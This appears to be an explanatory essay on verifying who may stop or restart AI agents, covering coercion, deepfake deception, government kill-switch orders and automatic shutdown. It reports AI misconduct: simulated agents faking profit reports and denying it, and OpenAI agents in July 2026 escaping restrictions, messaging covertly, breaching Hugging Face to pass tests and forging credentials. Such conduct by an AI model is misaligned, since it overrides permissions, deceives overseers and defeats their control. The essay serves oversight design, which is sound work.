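Suppose operator A passes the stronger check at 2:40 a.m. The check has confirmed a live face that matches her template, and her key was used to sign an order to restart the migration agent. The company might still be wrong to obey the order. Someone off camera may be threatening her, or someone posing as her manager may have told her that the fault is fixed. She may also have moved to payroll last month while her name stayed on the list of operators.

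Better liveness detection wouldn't help with any of these problems, because the face at the camera really is hers.

### An operator under threat

Burglar alarms have long partly addressed coercion with a duress code, a second PIN that appears to turn the alarm off but silently calls for help. A console could work the same way. If operator A used her duress PIN to stop the agent, the console could stop it and alert security, since a false stop usually does little harm. If she used it to restart the agent, the console should keep the agent paused without revealing this.

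That is easier if every restart has a built-in delay, because the screen can show the same message, "restart accepted for 3:40", whichever PIN she enters. The delay also gives her colleagues an hour to find out what is wrong and lets her withdraw a command she regrets.

Duress codes depend on a frightened person remembering a PIN that she has never needed before. They work less well against somebody who knows about them and refuses to leave until the agent is running. They also produce false alerts. As an invented example, suppose five operators each enter a PIN four times a year and enter the duress PIN by mistake 1% of the time. The company would get an average of one false alert every five years. If real coercion happened once in 50 years, 10 out of 11 alerts would be false. The response should therefore be something that does little harm when the alert is false, such as holding the restart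 and sending a guard to the control room.

Requiring a second operator in another building makes coercion harder, because someone threatening the first operator can't coerce the second in the same way. But that person could force the first operator to say that all is well, so the second has to examine the evidence for restarting, not just ask the first about it.

Most pressure at work is milder than this. A director who wants the migration finished by morning might hint that operator A's job depends on it. The operator is unlikely to enter a duress code against her own boss, and a second operator with the same boss has the same reason to give in. Perez points out that whoever profits from keeping a system running may have no incentive to interrupt it. A company could choose its second approver from a department that isn't responsible for the migration deadline, though a chief executive could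 still pressure both approvers.

### A real operator with false information

In 2024, fraudsters used a deepfaked video call to get an employee of the engineering firm Arup to transfer about $25 million. According to Hong Kong police, the employee had been suspicious of a message about a secret transaction, but then joined the call, where the people who looked like the firm's chief financial officer and other colleagues were all fakes.

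The employee who made the transfers would have passed a face check. They were alive, were who they claimed to be, and meant to send the money. The fake faces appeared on a video call, which a check on the employee would not have covered.

A face check at the console also can't show whether the operator has been deceived. If an impostor who looks and sounds like the head of engineering video-calls operator A and tells her to restart the agent, the check will confirm only that she is operator A. The company could add liveness checks to its video calls, but those wouldn't catch a false order sent by text message.

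The usual safeguard is an independent call-back. Operator A ends the call, looks up the head of engineering in the company directory, and calls the number listed there, never one supplied by the caller, to ask whether the order is real. The impostor then needs a convincing face and control of either the real manager's phone or the directory. This works only if the directory, like the templates and the record of authority, is outside the AI system's permissions.

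A call-back takes several minutes, and at 2:40 a.m. it may go unanswered. The delay is acceptable for a restart if the agent stays paused until somebody answers. For a stop, operator A should halt the agent first and call afterwards. The call proves only that the manager gave the order. If someone has deceived the manager, he will confirm it in good faith.

Deception can also keep an operator from issuing a command. If the caller persuades operator A that the deletions are part of a drill, she won't press anything, and the console will have no command to check.

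The AI system could be the source of the false information. Perez describes a case study in which simulated financial agents, facing dismissal, faked profit reports, overwrote the raw data and denied it when confronted. He warns that such experiments are stylised, that models often suspect they are being tested, and that nobody knows how often this happens in the real world. Still, it would be unwise to restart the migration agent solely on its own report that the fault is gone. Operator A needs evidence the agent couldn't have written, which a call to the manager won't provide. One example is a count of the surviving files made from an account the agent can't use.

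### Authority that has lapsed or never covered the command

A role record guards against lapsed authority only while it is up to date. If one operator changes jobs each year and the company takes 30 days to remove her from the record, it is wrong for 30/365, or about 8%, of the year. If the personnel system removes her within a day, the figure falls to at most about 0.3%.

The company could also make authority expire unless someone renews it, perhaps at the start of each shift. A forgotten entry would then disappear, but so would the authority of a real operator whose supervisor forgot to renew it. Expiry suits restarts better than stops, because an operator who moved to payroll last month can still recognise an agent that is deleting files, and letting her pause it does little harm.

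Other people may see the danger but have never had the authority to stop the system. Perez describes how California dealt with this at oil refineries after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Employers must give every employee the authority to recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit has the authority to order one. A company could similarly let any employee raise an alarm about an agent and require the operator on duty to respond.

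Even an accurate record can't give an operator power that her company lacks. Perez lists six places where someone might halt an agent, including the model, the server running the agent's program, and its connections to other services. Different firms often control these places. The operator may be entitled to shut down the program while the model provider keeps answering requests from a copy running elsewhere.

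The EU's AI Act can widen this gap. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes over the provider's legal duties, while the firm that trained the model may still be running it. As Perez observes, the duty to act can thus pass to the party less able to stop the system.

Missing authority seems to be common in practice. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, of which he kept 1,213. In roughly 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, people mostly lacked legal authority in cases of informational, economic and societal harm, such as deepfakes and fraud, and technical means in cases involving physical harm or AI agents. A database of reported incidents isn't a representative sample, and the models were judging what people could have done. But the pattern suggests that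 for agents like the one moving customer records, a company should first make sure the stop works and then decide who may use it.

### What a second approver has to add

Two-person approval can help with coercion, deception and lapsed authority, but only if the second person does more than pass another face check. The fifth paragraph of Article 14 of the AI Act, reprinted in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025), is a useful model. It covers remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance by comparing them with a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it.

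This rule doesn't apply to a console that compares operator A with her own template. EU or national lawmakers can also waive the second verification for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The article separately requires a stop button, but it doesn't require two people to approve a stop or a restart. Neither the verification rule nor the stop button requirement applies before December 2027.

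When two people must approve a restart, the most important requirement is that they judge separately. If one operator writes "fault fixed, please approve" and her colleague clicks yes, the log records two people even though only one made a judgement. Her colleague should examine the evidence before seeing her conclusion, and should be free to refuse without having to prove her wrong.

People are bad at reviewing a machine's requests. Perez cites research on automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even when it is wrong, and on how people's attention declines when they monitor a process that rarely needs them. An approver who has seen 50 good requests may barely read the next one.

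Langer and colleagues contrast two ways of testing human oversight. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm such things as whether a stop button exists and whether staff have been trained. Or researchers can watch people oversee a system and measure whether they notice errors and intervene. The checklist is cheap but may show little about whether oversight works. The experiment is expensive, and its result may not apply to another workplace.

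A company could run a small version of the experiment for restarts by occasionally sending its second approvers a request they should refuse. If they refused 30 in a row, the rule of three would put their failure rate below about 10%, assuming the trials were independent and nobody recognised them as drills. That is a weak guarantee, but a checklist wouldn't measure the failure rate.

### When the order comes from a government

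An order to stop an AI system may also come from outside the company. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a large developer to restrict or shut down a system after a serious incident. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The developer would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down.

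Incidents that could trigger an order include a loss of control, interference with a "lawful instruction" to shut down, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. Before issuing one, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force while the request was pending. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. Breaking the rules on emergency orders could bring a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

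The bill has not become law. In late November 2026 it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, its sponsor, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

The introduced text includes no method for a company to confirm that an order is authentic. Suppose an email that appears to come from the department arrives at 3 a.m., with an order to immediately shut down a model that millions of people use. Because the penalties are so high, whoever is on duty has a strong reason to obey before checking whether the order is real.

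The bill would require the company to confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out an order. A forged order should therefore come to light when the department receives a confirmation it didn't expect, but by then the model would already be off. To catch a forgery sooner, the company could call the department before acting, using a contact agreed in advance, or the department could digitally sign its orders so that companies could check them with a public key they already hold. The bill would also require the department to write binding rules within 90 days and voluntary standards within 180, and either could include such a procedure.

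The text doesn't set an end date for an order or describe how the department would lift one. A fake message lifting a genuine order could be worse than a fake order, because it could put a dangerous system back into service. A company would therefore need to authenticate that message at least as carefully as the order itself.

The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models suggests how little time a company might have to verify an order. Perez cites an Axios headline saying the company had 90 minutes to take down Fable. He also notes that the government never published the directive, so nobody could have compared a suspicious copy with an official one. Ninety minutes is enough time to call back and confirm an order if the company already knows whom to call.

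South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central administrative agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or limb, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The act doesn't define "central administrative agency", so a company would have to work out which officials can order a shutdown as well as whether the caller is one of them.

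Perez finds that no public authority in the EU can order a company's overseers to press the stop button that Article 14 requires. Since 2 August, the European Commission has had a separate power to require a company to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the EU market, The Next Web (2026) reports.

O'Grady (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, opposes all mandatory kill switches, arguing that they would amount to backdoors and threaten the security of critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s, was an encryption device with a built-in way for officials to unlock what it encrypted. The comparison is only partly fair, since the bill leaves the controls with the developer and lets the government issue orders. But an impostor wouldn't need access to the controls if a convincing letter could get the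 developer to use them. Perez, who favours shutdown powers, also warns that giving these powers to more people creates more opportunities for impersonation.

He proposes that emergency orders identify the activity to be stopped, give reasons, expire after a short period unless renewed, and state who may certify that it is safe to resume. The company could check those specific details when it called back, though they wouldn't prove where the order came from.

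### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI restarted its AI agents before it understood what they had been doing. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how agents in the company's research systems escaped their restrictions during training and cybersecurity tests. Agents that were supposed to work alone had been leaving each other messages in a shared store of software packages since May, and had also used the store to reach the internet.

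On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the store. The security team removed exposed credentials, closed one known route to higher privileges and rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the message board. OpenAI then resumed the tests. By 8 July, the agents had a new message board. Over the following days they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, largely to find a way to pass their tests. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, after a security alert.

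An internal team at OpenAI had noticed an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders handling the July outage didn't know the board existed or understand its significance when they restarted the tests. OpenAI doesn't suggest that an impostor approved the restart, so even a perfect identity check would have allowed it.

One agent planned to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but recognised that it shouldn't and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on, treating this as authorisation even though the other agent had no right to give it. OpenAI now trains its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. That may help, but requiring a signature the agent can't produce is a much stronger safeguard on restarts than relying on the agent to judge who is in charge.

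Signatures also failed in this incident, because on 13 July the agents obtained the package store's signing key and used it to forge administrator credentials. This is direct evidence that an operator's secret key should be kept where the AI system can't read it.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI has since put the burden of proof on staff who want to continue an activity after a serious alert. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring software that inspects a model's internal activity and passes anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, which then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

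This is a good rule for people who are unsure, because doubt leads to a pause. It also helps against a caller who claims the deletions are only a drill, since the responders would need evidence of that. But it could be slow. If each stage took the full 30 minutes, an agent deleting 50 files a second, the rate imagined earlier, would delete 180,000 files before anyone paused it.

The rule also creates a new message to authenticate, because a verdict of "false alarm" acts as permission for the agent to keep running. An impostor who could log in as a responder might do more damage by sending that message than by forging a stop. OpenAI's two posts don't describe how responders prove who they are. A company copying the procedure could require two of the three teams to sign the verdict, but let any one team pause the agent.

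According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved that monitoring with hindsight from the investigation, so the monitoring may work less well on a different kind of incident. Someone also still has to understand the alert. A staff member had seen part of the problem in May, but the tests continued.

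### How automatic stops move the problem

For now, people do the pausing at OpenAI, but its stated goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. In September the company told two members of Congress that its engineers were building "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026).

If software stops the agent, nobody has to prove who they are when proof is hardest to give. The stop can still work if the camera is broken and operator A is asleep. An attacker can't halt the agent by forging a command, though he might be able to set off the monitor. Authority is harder to settle afterwards, when someone asks to restart the agent.

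A related proposal would build the stop into the hardware. According to Axios, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that AI chips run only with a valid licence, so a chip would stop unless someone renewed its licence. Perez notes that the value of this depends on who decides on renewals and what evidence they use.

The table compares these arrangements. The last column is an inference from how each one works.

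| Arrangement | If nobody responds | Message that most needs authenticating |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's stop button | The agent keeps running | Restart |
| OpenAI's 30-minute rule | The agent keeps running until a responder pauses it | "False alarm", or restart |
| Automatic shutdown | The agent stops if the monitor detects the problem | Restart |
| Licensed chips | The chips stop when the licence expires | Licence renewal |

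Automatic stops would also make restarts much more common. Suppose a company has 10,000 agent runs a day and its monitor wrongly halts 0.1% of them (both figures are invented). Staff would have to approve ten restarts a day. If two people each spent ten minutes on every restart, that would take more than three hours of staff time a day, and they would be under pressure to spend less. They could start approving requests out of habit, and a false request would be easier to miss. The company might require two-person approval only for agents that can do serious harm and let one operator restart the rest.

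The manual stop would still be necessary, because monitors miss things. Axios describes a test in which Anthropic's monitoring faced 40 simulated attacks ten times each. It caught only eight of them every time and missed 20 every time, so an automatic stop linked to it would never have halted the agent in those 20. Anthropic designed the attacks specially for the test, so the share missed is weak evidence of how the monitoring would handle ordinary misbehaviour.

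OpenAI's more recent restarts have relied on evidence as well as permission. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused models in its research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited and more secure way to run code, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. It also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold while staff did smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour. OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it, but in its posts it doesn't name those people or describe how it will authenticate them.

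A company could link a restart approval to the evidence behind it by adding one field to the signed command described earlier. Let *E* be the report showing that the fault is fixed, and let *h*(*E*) be its digest. Each approver signs

*σ* = Sign*ₖ*(restart, *g*, *t*, *n*, *h*(*E*))

where *g*, *t* and *n* are the agent, the time and the random number, as before. The approval is then valid only for that version of the report, so an approval for Monday's fault can't serve for Tuesday's. The company would also need to check that the report came from a source the agent can't alter.

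The signature would show which report operator A approved, but not whether she read it. Even a careful reader might have approved the restart in July, because an outage report that left out the message board would have looked complete.
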